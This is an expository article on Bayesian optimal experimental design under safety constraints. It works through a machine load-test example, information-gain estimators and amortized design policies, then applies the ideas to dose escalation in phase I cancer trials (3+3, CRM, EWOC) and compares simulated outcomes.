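# Safe decision-making through Bayesian optimal experimental design

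## How Bayesian experimental design chooses a measurement

Bayesian optimal experimental design is a branch of statistics for choosing measurements. The experimenter writes down a probability model of the system under study, uses it to calculate how much information each possible measurement would provide on average, and makes the measurement expected to provide the most. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reports successful uses in psychology, physics, neuroscience and engineering, but describes uptake as comparatively modest, partly because the calculations used to require too much computation for most practical work.

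The score does not account for damage, so the basic method will select a toxic dose, or an engine setting just past the pressure at which a part fails, if that is the most informative choice. Safe versions of the method add a safety constraint, a condition that an experiment or decision must meet, such as keeping a pressure below a limit. Nobody knows beforehand exactly which measurements meet the condition, so the experimenter has to judge that from a model, usually the same one used to rank the measurements, and the model can be wrong.

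### Information as a number

The design, x, is whatever the experimenter sets before measuring, such as a dose, an input or a group size. The outcome is y, and the unknown quantity is θ. The prior, p(θ), is the probability the experimenter assigns to each possible value of θ before seeing the data. The likelihood, p(y | θ, x), is the probability of each outcome under design x for a given value of θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the probabilities sum to one. The result is the posterior, p(θ | y, x), which is the experimenter's probability for each value of θ after seeing the data.

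In 1956 Lindley used entropy, a measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, to score experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Entropy is minus the average of log p(θ), measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, four have 2 bits, and a certainty has 0. The information gained from an outcome is the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior. Because the outcome is not known in advance, the experiment's score is the average of this difference over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability under the model. This score is called the expected information gain, or EIG.

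Another measure of information gain is how far an outcome moves the experimenter's probabilities. This is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which is the average of log p(θ | y, x) − log p(θ) when θ follows the posterior. For a single outcome, it can disagree with the drop in entropy. Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that a part is sound, and a bad reading lowers that to 50%. The entropy rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit, so the gain measured by entropy is negative. But the engineer has clearly learned something from the reading, and the divergence is positive, at 1.2 bits.

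The two measures agree when averaged over outcomes. The average of log p(θ | y, x) is minus the expected entropy of the posterior. The posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of their outcomes, average to the prior, so the average of log p(θ) is minus the entropy of the prior. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the expected drop in entropy, which is the EIG as defined above.

Bayes' rule supplies a further form. The ratio of p(θ | y, x) to p(θ) equals the ratio of p(y | θ, x) to p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability of the outcome averaged over the prior. Therefore

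The expected information gain of a measurement x, EIG(x), is the average of log p(y | θ, x) − log p(y | x), with θ drawn from the prior and y from the likelihood.

The EIG is the mutual information between θ and the outcome y. Mutual information is symmetrical, so observing y reduces uncertainty about θ by as much, on average, as learning θ would reduce uncertainty about y. A measurement therefore has a high EIG if the experimenter cannot predict its outcome now but could if they knew θ.

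### A load test

Suppose a machine breaks once the load on it reaches an unknown threshold, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8. A test that the machine survives leaves it unchanged. The design is the load to test, and the outcome is whether the machine breaks.

A test at load 4 breaks the machine if its breaking load is 1, 2, 3 or 4, which has probability 1/2. Either outcome leaves four equally likely values, so the entropy falls from 3 bits to 2 and the EIG is 1 bit, the maximum for a test with two possible outcomes. A test at load 1 breaks the machine with probability 1/8. A break would identify the breaking load, a gain of 3 bits, while no break would leave seven values, a gain of only 0.19 bits. The EIG is therefore 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19, or 0.54 bits.

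The mutual-information form gives the same numbers faster. The breaking load determines the outcome, so the EIG equals the entropy of the outcome, which is symmetrical around a break probability of 1/2. The chance of a break is 3/8 at load 3 and 5/8 at load 5, so both loads have an EIG of 0.95 bits, and the EIG alone gives no reason to prefer the lighter load.

An engineer who would rather keep the machine intact can impose a chance constraint, which is a safety constraint that must hold with at least a stated probability. Suppose the machine must survive each test with probability at least 4/5, so the chance of a break can be at most 1/5 per test. At first, only load 1 meets this constraint. If the machine survives load 1, seven possible values remain, and load 2 now has a 1/7 chance of breaking it, which is within the limit. The engineer can keep increasing the load this way for some time.

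| Load | Chance of a break in this test, if the machine has survived so far | Chance of a break by this point in the run | Permitted under the cap of 1/5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | Yes |
| 2 | 1/7 | 2/8 | Yes |
| 3 | 1/6 | 3/8 | Yes |
| 4 | 1/5 | 4/8 | Yes |
| 5 | 1/4 | 5/8 | No |

Each test from load 1 to load 4 obeys the cap of 1/5, but a limit on each test does not limit the risk of the whole run. The machine breaks during the run if its breaking load is 4 or less, which has probability 1/2, the same risk as going straight to load 4. Four tests that each sit exactly at the cap would carry a combined risk of 1 − (4/5)⁴, or about 0.59. If the engineer had applied the limit of 1/5 to the whole run, the run would have had to end after load 1, yielding 0.54 bits.

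The gradual run is no safer for the machine than the single test at load 4, but it yields 2 bits of information on average instead of 1. If the machine breaks during the gradual run, the engineer knows exactly which load broke it.

The run cannot proceed to load 5. The safe set, the designs rated safe enough to try under the current model, now consists of loads 1 to 4, and the engineer already knows how the machine behaves at all of them. Two bits of uncertainty remain, and no permitted test can reduce them. The machine may be good for load 7, but under this cap the engineer will never find out. Caution can thus stop learning entirely, even when all the evidence about the machine has been good.

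### Computing the EIG when no formula exists

In the load test, every sum has eight terms. In most realistic models, p(y | x) is an integral over all values of θ with no closed form. The integral is different for each outcome, and its logarithm must then be averaged over outcomes. The traditional method is nested Monte Carlo, which estimates both the integral and the outer average from random draws. The experimenter draws N values of θ from the prior and simulates an outcome from each. For each simulated outcome, the experimenter draws M fresh values of θ and estimates p(y | x) by averaging the outcome's probability under each of them. The EIG estimate is the mean of the N log ratios.

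The estimate of the EIG is biased upwards. Each inner mean is correct on average, but the logarithm curves downwards, so the log of a noisy mean falls on average below the log of the true value, and the estimate subtracts that log. Increasing N alone does not remove this bias. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) shows that if N grows while M stays fixed, the random scatter vanishes but an error remains. Both have to grow, and the amount of computation is proportional to N times M. According to the convergence rates in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, the best split makes M proportional to the square root of N. The typical error then shrinks with the cube root of the computation, rather than the square root as for an ordinary Monte Carlo average. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about a thousand times the computation instead of a hundred.

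Nested Monte Carlo is still used because it is simple and eventually converges. *BoxingGym* (2025), a benchmark for automated experimental design, uses it for those reasons. But its bias makes it awkward to optimise over. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) gives the estimator's bias and noise as a reason for choosing designs at random from a well-tuned distribution instead of picking the single design that appears best.

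*Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) builds on the contrastive bound, which takes the inner mean over L fresh "contrastive" draws of θ and the value of θ that generated the outcome. Including that value makes the estimate too low on average instead of too high, so its average is a lower bound on the EIG that tightens as L grows.

In the load test at load 4, with one contrastive draw, the extra breaking load implies the same outcome as the original half the time, which gives a log ratio of 0. The other half of the time it implies the opposite outcome, which gives a log ratio of 1. The bound is therefore 0.5 bits, while the true value is 1 bit. It rises to 0.78 bits with three contrastive draws and 0.90 with seven. If the inner mean left out the original value, it would be zero whenever all the contrastive draws implied the opposite outcome, and the estimate would be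 infinite.

A lower bound is also the right thing to maximise. If scores can be too high, a search for the highest-scoring design tends to end on designs where the error is large. A high lower bound shows that the design is at least that informative, provided the model is right. In *Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs* (2020), Takashi Goda and colleagues instead write the EIG as an infinite series of corrections, each from doubling the inner sample. Their method computes one correction at random and reweights it, which gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient with a finite expected amount of computation per draw.

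### Policies trained before the experiment

Most experiments consist of many measurements. The conventional procedure is to compute the posterior after each outcome, use it as the new prior, and search again for the design with the highest EIG. This is slow and also greedy, because it looks only one measurement ahead. Foster and colleagues illustrate the problem with greedy planning using the task of placing two breakpoints on a line to cut it into segments as even as possible. A greedy planner puts the first breakpoint at 1/2, and no choice of the second can then produce segments as even as those from the best placement, 1/3 and 2/3.

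Their alternative, Deep Adaptive Design (DAD), trains a design policy, here a neural network that maps the results so far to the next design. Training happens entirely in simulation. The computer draws a value of θ from the prior, lets the network choose a design, simulates the outcome, feeds both back to the network, and repeats until the run ends. It then scores the run with a contrastive bound and adjusts the network's weights to raise the score. No posterior is needed at any point, because the total EIG of a run equals the expected sum of the EIGs of its steps, and the bound applies directly to the total. During the live experiment, each choice takes a single pass through the network.

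DAD's reported gains are large in some problems and slight in others. In one test, which was to locate two hidden sources from 30 measurements of signal strength, Foster and colleagues put DAD's total EIG between 10.9 and 12.4 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), compared with 8.8 to 8.9 for the best fixed set of locations. A conventional adaptive method that recomputed everything at each step reached about 8.8 to 9.1 nats and took 8,963 seconds to choose its designs, while DAD took 0.05 seconds. In an epidemic model with four observation times to choose, DAD's advantage over the conventional method was almost entirely speed, since its EIG was 2.11, compared with 2.08 for the conventional method and 2.02 for fixed times.

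This kind of policy depends on the model both to generate its training runs and to score them. *Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova et al., 2025) therefore pauses the experiment at one or more points, computes the posterior from the real data, and briefly retrains the policy for the remaining measurements. When the task was to locate one source with ten measurements, an update after the sixth raised the total EIG from 7.04 to 7.76. In a 20-question psychology experiment on how people choose between money now and more money later, an update after the tenth question raised it from 4.78 to 6.71. Updates worked best a little past the midpoint, when there was enough data to learn from and enough measurements left to benefit.

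In their most telling test, Hedman and colleagues trained the policy under one prior and drew the true source locations from another. As the two priors diverged, the information that DAD collected fell essentially to zero, while the updated policy still collected some. Updating the policy takes computing time during the experiment. In the source-finding problem, about a minute was enough for a significant gain, but even that is too long when a survey respondent is waiting for the next question.

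*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the interruption by giving the network another input. At the start of a live experiment, the user can supply their own prior or data from earlier runs, and a trained filter discards whatever conflicts with the outcomes so far. On four benchmarks, this sped up the early stage when the extra knowledge was reliable and did little damage when it was not. However, the filter excludes all the outside knowledge until the first outcome arrives, because it has nothing to check that knowledge against before then. The knowledge therefore can't help the user avoid a harmful first measurement.

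None of these policies accounts for harm, and planning further ahead doesn't change that. Suppose the engineer has one machine and four tests, and wants only to maximize total EIG. Testing loads 1, 2, 4 and 6 in turn until the machine breaks yields 2.25 bits, the most that four tests can yield, but breaks the machine with probability 3/4. Testing loads 1 to 4 instead yields 2 bits, only a quarter of a bit less, and lowers the probability of breaking the machine to 1/2.

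### Curves instead of numbers

In many engineering problems the unknown is a whole curve, such as an engine's temperature at every valve setting. The standard model for such a curve is the Gaussian process, a probability model over functions. The experimenter specifies a covariance function k(x, x′), which describes how strongly the curve's values at two inputs vary together. The covariance is high for neighbouring inputs and close to zero for distant ones. Given some noisy readings, the model gives a normal distribution for the curve's value at each input x, with the mean as the best estimate and the variance s²(x) as a measure of uncertainty. After a single reading at x₁, for example, the variance at x is k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the measurement noise.

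The EIG now has an exact formula. A normal distribution with variance v has entropy ½ log(2πe·v). Before the reading at x, the outcome has variance s²(x) + σ², the uncertainty about the curve plus the noise. If someone revealed the curve, only σ² would remain. The mutual information is the difference of the two entropies:

EIG(x) = ½ log(1 + s²(x) / σ²).

The expected information gain rises with s²(x), so if the noise is the same everywhere, the most informative input is the one where the model is most uncertain. Suppose the prior variance is 1 everywhere and the noise variance is 0.25. The first reading yields 1.16 bits wherever the experimenter takes it. A second reading at the same input would yield only 0.42 bits, but one far away would again yield 1.16, so without other constraints the method favors inputs far from those already measured.

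The model is also least informative about safety at those distant inputs. Safe methods use the variance a second time to draw a confidence bound, a band around the estimate that contains the true function everywhere with a stated probability if its assumptions hold. These assumptions often include a cap on the RKHS norm, a measure of how complex the function is relative to the chosen model. The methods then allow only inputs where the whole band lies on the safe side of the limit. The variance depends on where the readings are taken but not on their values, so for a fixed covariance function and noise level the experimenter could work out the most informative sequence of inputs before taking any readings. The values matter for deciding which of those inputs are safe.

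### When no setting of the model is right

So far we have assumed that the model's probabilities are correct. A model is misspecified when no value of its parameters θ makes p(y | θ, x) match the true distribution of outcomes. This differs from having a poor prior. If the engineer had thought low breaking loads much likelier than high ones, and the true breaking load was 7, the prior would have been poor, but 7 was among the possibilities and enough tests could have corrected the engineer's beliefs. Suppose instead that every load the machine survives weakens it a little. Then no fixed breaking load from 1 to 8 describes the machine, and updating within the model cannot correct the figures in the table. The fourth test, whose risk under the model is exactly the cap of 1/5, may be much riskier.

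*BoxingGym* acknowledges that the EIG values an experiment on the assumption that the model describes the outcomes, which in general it does not. A wrong model spoils the analysis of data in ordinary statistics, but in experimental design it also determines which data the experimenter collects. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* describes occasional failures in which the procedure keeps returning to similar designs and gathers a poor data set. With a safety constraint, the experimenter also relies on the same wrong model to certify that the next measurement is harmless.

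### Free evidence and harmful measurements

The well-known argument that gathering evidence can never be a mistake gives no reassurance here. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never lowers their expected utility by making a free observation before choosing an act, where utility is the numerical value the agent puts on a result. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces versions of the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

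The proof compares an agent who observes before acting with one who doesn't. The first can choose the best act for each possible observation, while the second must choose one act for all of them. Since the first agent can always choose the same act as the second, their expected utility is at least as high, and it is strictly higher if some observation would lead to a better choice. Mathematically, the average of the maxima is never less than the maximum of the averages.

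Good added the proviso "that the cost is negligible". Ahmed and Salow give a fuller definition in *Don't Look Now*, where an observation is "free" only if it has no cost of any kind, whether in money, time or opportunity, and doesn't affect any event on which the success of the available acts depends. A test that can break the machine violates both conditions.

For example, suppose the owner earns an amount equal to the load at which the machine runs, provided it holds. A break costs 3, whether in a test or in use, and an idle machine earns nothing. With no further evidence, the best choice is to run at load 2 or load 3, worth 0.75 on average. Suppose also that an old drawing shows, at no cost, whether the machine would hold at load 4. If it would, the owner runs it at 4 and earns 4. If not, no load beats leaving it idle. The average is 2, which is above 0.75 and consistent with the theorem.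 Testing the machine at load 4 instead gives the same 1 bit of information, but the machine breaks half the time, at a cost of 3. This lowers the average to 0.5, so the owner does better to run the machine at load 2 or 3 without testing.

The calculation changes if there is a second machine that breaks at the same load. Testing the first machine at load 4 is then worth 0.5 for that machine and 2 for the second, or 2.5 in total, compared with 1.5 for running both without a test. A harmful measurement can therefore be worth making, but the benefit may go to something or someone other than the one that bears the risk.

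The theorem has other exceptions, which do not involve physical damage. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who must choose between a crime novel and a biography and can first find out, for free, who the villain is. Knowing would spoil the novel, so the reader sensibly declines. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose hand points to one of sixty positions. An observer can read it only to within one position, and can bet on whether the position is odd or even. If the hand is at 53, a glance narrows it to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the observer bets on even and loses. The same happens at every position. This example is controversial because it assumes that the observer cannot tell what their own evidence is. It matters less in a laboratory where the instrument's reading is recorded and the likelihood describes its error.

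In principle, an experimenter could include harm in the utility function. Bernardo showed in 1979 that maximising expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility, so the utility function could also subtract the harm from a breakage from the value of what the test would teach. This requires putting harm and information on the same scale, which is difficult. Bernardo noted that scientists seldom have a clear idea of the utility of their results, and it is even harder to say how many bits of information a broken engine or a poisoned volunteer is worth. A safety constraint avoids this comparison by setting a limit, but the experimenter must specify what the limit applies to.

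### Each test, the whole run, the final decision

Suppose the engineer tests a prototype to choose a load rating for a line of identical machines. A safety limit can apply to each test, so that no single load has more than a 1/5 chance of breaking the prototype. It can apply to the whole series of tests, so that the prototype survives all of them with probability at least 4/5. Or it can apply to the final decision, so that the machines customers use can withstand their rated load.

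Safe testing does not guarantee a safe final decision, and a safe decision can follow from unsafe testing. An engineer who runs no tests and rates the machines at load 4 puts no prototype at risk, but the rating is wrong with probability 1/2. An engineer who increases the load step by step from 1 until the prototype breaks is certain to destroy it, but can then rate the line one step below the breaking load with no risk to customers, if the model is right. Which engineer has behaved safely depends on who or what could be harmed. Most people would choose the second engineer when the tests endanger only a prototype on a bench. If each test were a dose given to a volunteer, a safe final decision would hardly excuse the tests that led to it.

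A strict limit on risk during testing can also move the risk to customers. With a cap of 1/5 on the whole run, the engineer has to stop after load 1. If the prototype has survived, a rating of 1 is safe but probably leaves most of the machines' capacity unused. A rating of 2 fails with probability 1/7 and a rating of 4 with probability 3/7, and those failures would happen while customers were using the machines.

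## Raising the dose in a first drug trial

Phase I cancer trials give a new drug or combination to people for the first time. Unlike a machine on a test bench, a patient in one of these trials may benefit greatly from taking part. *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) describes the usual participants as people with advanced cancer who have run out of standard treatments. With traditional chemotherapy, a higher dose usually works better, but too high a dose can seriously injure the patient. Too low a dose may waste their last chance of treatment. *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Bartroff and Lai, 2011) cites a 1991 review in which few phase I patients responded to treatment and many had received doses that later proved too low to work.

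The trial aims to find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the dose at which a chosen proportion of patients would have a toxic reaction serious enough to limit the dose. Investigators often set this proportion between 20% and 35%, higher if the reaction is reversible and lower if it is life-threatening. With a target of one third, even at the MTD one patient in three has such a reaction on average. An "overdose" here means any dose above the MTD, whether or not the patient reacts badly to it.

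Most phase I trials have used the 3+3 rule. The investigators treat three patients at the lowest dose and move up a level if none has a toxic reaction. If one does, they treat three more at the same dose, and move up only if those three have no reaction. Two or more reactions end the trial, and the dose one level down becomes the MTD. The rule has no explicit target rate and does not use results from other doses. Chance can also easily lead to a wrong decision. A dose that harms half of patients passes with probability 0.17, and a dose that harms a tenth fails with probability 0.09.

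### The continual reassessment method

In 1990 O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method (CRM), which uses every result so far to choose each dose. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019) set out the steps in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*. The investigators fix the target rate and guess the risk of a toxic reaction at each dose. They also choose a curve whose shape depends on one or two unknown parameters. In the simplest version, the risk at each dose is the guess raised to a power a. The guesses are right if a is 1, too low if it is below 1, and too high if it is above 1. After each patient or small group, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of the possible values of a, and the next patient receives the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

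Suppose there are five doses with guessed risks of 4%, 9%, 25%, 36% and 49%, and the target risk is 25%. Suppose also that a is equally likely to be 1/2, 1 or 2. The estimated risk at each dose is the average of the risks given by these three values of a, weighted by their current probabilities.

| Results so far | Estimated risk at dose 2 | At dose 3 | At dose 4 | Next dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
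| None | 13% | 27% | 36% | 3 |
| One patient at dose 3, toxic reaction | 21% | 39% | 49% | 2 |
| One patient at dose 3, no reaction | 10% | 23% | 32% | 3 |
| Two patients at dose 3, no reactions | 8% | 19% | 28% | 4 |

When the method moves up to dose 4, nobody has taken that dose yet. Its estimated risk has fallen from 36% to 28% only because the curve links its risk to that of dose 3. This link makes the method efficient, but also means that the evidence for the safety of an untried dose comes partly from the investigators' choice of curve.

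Wheeler and colleagues describe a leukaemia trial in which this mattered. It had five possible doses, from 0.5 to 6 mg per square metre of body surface per day, and a target risk of toxic reaction of 33%. After three patients had taken the lowest dose without a toxic reaction, the model recommended the highest, twelve times as large. The investigators refused and gave the next three patients 3 mg. One of them had a toxic reaction. The investigators then moved to 5 mg, where four of twelve patients had toxic reactions, and chose 5 mg as the MTD. The final estimate of the risk at 6 mg was 53%.

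Wheeler and colleagues now recommend that investigators never skip an untried dose and start no higher than their initial guess at the maximum tolerated dose. Another common safeguard bars any dose increase immediately after a toxic reaction. Investigators impose these rules separately from the probability model, and the leukaemia trial shows why they want them.

### A cap on the chance of an overdose

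The continual reassessment method (CRM) treats a dose slightly above the target as no worse than one equally far below it. In a version that allows any dose on a continuous scale, the next patient receives the posterior mean of the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). If the posterior is symmetric, that dose has an even chance of being an overdose.

In 1998 Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed escalation with overdose control (EWOC), which caps the posterior probability that the next patient's dose exceeds the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), commonly at 0.25. The patient receives the dose at which that probability equals the cap. Suppose the investigators' belief about the MTD is normal, with a mean of 100 mg and a standard deviation of 20 mg. A quarter of a normal distribution lies more than 0.674 standard deviations below its mean, so the next dose is 100 − 0.674 × 20, or about 86.5 mg. If later results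 leave the mean at 100 mg but halve the standard deviation, the dose rises to 93.3 mg. Patients receive more of the drug as the investigators become surer of the MTD, even if their best estimate of it does not change.

The cap also implies a trade-off between overdosing and underdosing. Suppose each milligram above the MTD carries a penalty of 1 − α and each milligram below it a penalty of α. Raising the dose slightly increases the penalty at a rate of 1 − α per milligram if the dose is already too high, and reduces it at a rate of α if the dose is still too low. The two effects balance when the probability that the dose is too high is α. With a cap of 0.25, an overdose therefore counts as three times as bad as an equally large underdose. Tighiouart and Rogatko suggest that investigators could choose the cap based on this ratio. They also report a proof that EWOC's dose sequence has the smallest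 average underdose among all sequences that stay within the cap.

EWOC's cap is a chance constraint on each patient's dose, so the chance that somebody in the trial receives an overdose is much higher than 0.25. If the model is right, the cap limits the expected share of patients overdosed to a quarter, or six patients in a trial of 24. The share who have toxic reactions can be higher, because patients can also react badly to doses below the MTD.

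### Choosing doses for information

Both methods give the next patient the dose that seems best for that patient, and the investigators learn whatever they can from the result. A design meant to maximize information would use quite different doses.

Suppose the risk follows a logistic curve, in which the log odds of a toxic reaction rise in a straight line with the dose. The investigators split the patients equally between two doses, x₁ and x₂, with risks p₁ and p₂. The precision with which they can estimate the whole curve depends on the product

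p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) × (x₂ − x₁)².

Statisticians call the design that maximises this product D-optimal. In a large trial it is also close to the design with the highest EIG, because the posterior is nearly normal and its entropy falls as the product rises. The first two factors are largest when the risks are near one half, where the outcome is hardest to predict, and the third is larger when the doses are further apart. The product is largest when half the patients get a dose with an 18% risk and half get a dose with an 82% risk, so on average half of all the patients would have a serious toxic reaction.

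Now suppose no dose may exceed an MTD with a risk of one third. The upper dose moves down to the MTD, and the lower one to a risk of about 5%, to keep the two doses apart. The average risk falls from 50% to 19%. The trial would need almost twice as many patients to reach the same precision.

These figures assume that the investigators already know the curve they are trying to estimate. *Bayesian optimal designs for Phase I clinical trials* (Haines, Perevozskaya and Rosenberger, 2003) accounts for uncertainty about the curve by using constrained Bayesian designs. In the sequential version, as Bartroff and Lai describe it, the next dose maximises the information averaged over the posterior, subject to the posterior probability that that dose exceeds a limiting dose staying below a set value. The limiting dose can be the MTD, as in EWOC, or a somewhat higher dose for a looser constraint.

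A lower limit on the dose also reduces the information gained per patient. Sverdlov, Ryeznik and Wong (2025), in *LORDs*, computed optimal designs for trials that record both toxicity and benefit, with doses from 0.3 to 320 mg. In one scenario, the MTD was 80 mg and the lowest dose likely to be useful was 2.5 mg. With only the upper limit, the best design assigned 28% of patients to 0.3 mg, 36% to about 10 mg and 36% to 80 mg. The 0.3 mg dose was unlikely to help the patients who received it, but it was informative about the curve. When every patient had to receive at least 2.5 mg, the best design assigned 45% to that dose and 47% to 80 mg. Achieving the same precision then required about 35% more patients, and about 75% more in a second scenario.

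Sverdlov and colleagues also question the goal of finding the MTD. Some newer drugs, such as those that target a particular molecule in the tumour, can be fully effective at doses well below it. In their first scenario, the dose most likely to help without a toxic reaction was 15.6 mg, about a fifth of the MTD. For such a drug, a trial that records only toxicity could estimate the MTD accurately and still lead researchers to recommend far too high a dose.

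### How the methods compare in simulated trials

Bartroff and Lai (2010), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications*, simulated 2,000 trials of each method for a colon cancer drug, 5-fluorouracil. Each trial had 24 patients, doses between 140 and 425 mg per square metre and a target rate of one third. They ran the 3+3 rule with ten dose levels and again with twenty.

| Method | Patients overdosed | Patients with a toxic reaction | Typical error in the final MTD estimate, as a share of the dose range |
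|---|---|---|---|
| CRM | 62.7% | 36.4% | 11.8% |
| EWOC, cap of 0.25 | 19.7% | 26.2% | 13.8% |
| D-optimal with an overdose limit of 0.05 | 3.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| 3+3, ten levels | 0.9% | 17.1% | 13.8% |
| 3+3, twenty levels | 0.8% | 14.1% | 16.1% |

The CRM estimated the MTD most accurately but overdosed more than three fifths of its patients. The 3+3 rule overdosed almost nobody, mainly because it gave most patients too low a dose. With ten dose levels, it estimated the MTD as accurately as EWOC did. Bartroff and Lai attribute this to a lucky spacing of the doses, because with twenty levels many trials ended before the dose had risen far enough. Investigators seldom know the right spacing in advance.

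The constrained D-optimal design's final estimate in the table is surprisingly less accurate than the CRM's, even though it was the only one of these methods designed to gather information. The strict overdose limit kept its doses well below the MTD. With only 24 patients, a tight enough safety constraint can probably eliminate an information-seeking design's whole advantage.

The same simulations included a compromise between treating patients and learning. Investigators assign a loss to each patient's overdose or underdose and to the error in the final estimate, then choose doses to keep the expected total low. Calculating this exactly is impractical because each dose affects every later decision. Bartroff and Lai approximated it by simulating the rest of the trial for each candidate dose, with EWOC choosing the later doses. This cut the total loss by almost 30% compared with EWOC and reduced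 the typical error to 12.6% of the range, but it overdosed 29% of patients instead of 20% and took 49 minutes of computing per simulated trial. A weighted average of the EWOC dose and an information-seeking dose took 0.4 seconds and lost only part of the improvement.

All these results are somewhat biased toward the Bayesian methods, because the simulations drew each true MTD from the same prior that the methods used. Even under good conditions, no method reliably finds the right dose in so small a trial. According to *Phase I oncology trials incorporating patient choice of dose*, in one scenario from the original 1990 paper, the CRM picked the correct one of six doses only about 45% of the time.

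### When the prior or the curve is wrong

*A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* attributes the CRM's limited acceptance to the fear that wrong initial estimates could expose patients to toxic doses. That fear is reasonable, and it also applies to EWOC. When Bartroff and Lai placed the true MTD low in the prior's range, at about 183 mg per square metre, 46% of patients received overdoses under EWOC, despite its 25% cap, and 65% did under the CRM. The cap limits the probability of overdose computed from the investigators' beliefs, which were too optimistic.

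A cautious start reduces overdoses, but not enough to bring them back under the cap. When Bartroff and Lai had their look-ahead method treat the first six patients under a modified 3+3 rule before relying fully on the model, the share of patients overdosed fell from 39% to 33%.

Defenders of the CRM reply that the curve does not have to be right everywhere. As Wheeler and colleagues explain, a one-parameter model can give a reliable estimate of the MTD even if its estimates for distant doses are poor, because most of the later patients receive doses near the MTD and their results correct the curve there. This is a good defence of the final estimate, but a weaker one of the doses given to early patients, which are chosen before that correction, and phase I trials are short. In an EWOC trial that began in 1999, described by Tighiouart and Rogatko, the 95% interval for the MTD still ran from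 about 160 to 536 mg per square metre after 33 patients.

Adding patients to a trial does not fix a model that omits something important. In another cancer trial, of naptumonab estafenatox, Tighiouart and Rogatko showed that ignoring a patient characteristic that predicted toxicity would have led to many severe side effects and left a significant proportion of other patients underdosed. Because no single MTD suited every patient, estimating one more precisely would not have solved the problem.

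Fitted curves may perform worst when a drug has no safe dose. *Optimal Biological Dose Combination Finding* (2026) simulated trials of drug combinations in which every option was too toxic. A rule-based method that compared raw proportions correctly rejected all the options in 94.5% of trials. A method that fitted a parametric curve did so in only 39.1%, and a third method, which relied less on a fitted curve, did so in 18.4%. In other scenarios, however, the rule-based method often rejected every option even though an acceptable one existed.

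The share of patients overdosed can also make a trial look more harmful than it is. In one of Bartroff and Lai's 2011 scenarios, a version of EWOC overdosed 73% of patients, but 34.2% had a toxic reaction, barely above the target of 33.3%. Risk rose so slowly with dose that a dose well above the MTD was hardly riskier than the MTD. Where risk rises steeply with dose, a much smaller share of overdoses could cause more harm.

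### Slow escalation and late side effects

EWOC's caution can keep patients on doses too low to help, especially if the prior rules out any MTD above a fixed maximum. One remedy is a prior with no upper bound. Another is to raise the cap on the probability of an overdose as the investigators learn more and a large overdose becomes less likely. The trial that began in 1999 raised its cap from 0.3 to 0.5. By the end, patients were receiving the posterior median of the MTD, which carries the even chance of an overdose that EWOC was meant to avoid.

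A rising cap can also raise the dose straight after a toxic reaction. Suppose the belief about the MTD has a mean of 100 mg and a standard deviation of 10 mg, and the cap is 0.30, so the patient receives 94.8 mg. The patient reacts badly, and the mean falls to 99 mg. If the schedule lifts the cap to 0.35, the next patient receives 95.1 mg. *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control* (Wheeler, 2016) showed that some published schedules can do this, but a fixed cap cannot. *A toxicity-dependent feasibility bound for the escalation with overdose control approach* (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2015) proposed making the cap depend on the toxic reactions seen so far.

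Late side effects are harder to deal with because investigators usually choose the next dose after one cycle of treatment, which lasts three to six weeks. By the time a reaction appears in the third month, more patients have already been treated. EWOC does not require complete results before each new dose, but if patients join quickly, many may receive a dose before anyone knows how earlier patients responded. Time-to-event versions of the CRM give partial weight to patients still under observation, so someone halfway through the period without a reaction counts as roughly half a good result. In *A novel model of the continual reassessment method in Phase I trial*, Zhang, Lei and Zhu (2023) instead built the CRM on the Cox model, a standard model of the time until an event. Such methods make better use of incomplete results, but they cannot detect a reaction that occurs after observation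 ends.

Doctors have been slow to adopt model-based methods. According to figures collected by Wheeler and colleagues, 1.6% of phase I trials published between 1991 and 2006 used them, rising to 5.4% of those published between 2008 and 2014. One reason for the slow adoption was a fear that doctors could not overrule the model, although the leukaemia investigators did overrule it.

### What regulators advise

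In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, which covers the use of data from earlier trials, the criteria for success and the evaluation of a trial's expected performance. It focuses mainly on primary inference, the analysis that supports a trial's main conclusion about safety or effectiveness, so it bears on dose escalation only indirectly. The FDA expects Bayesian methods to be especially valuable for rare diseases and children's diseases, where there are few patients to study.

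The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, reads the draft as the agency's clearest endorsement of these methods so far, on the condition that companies justify how they use earlier data and show that it will not bias the results. The simulations with a misplaced prior suggest that a phase I trial needs the same scrutiny, because an overly optimistic prior harms patients before it distorts any conclusion.

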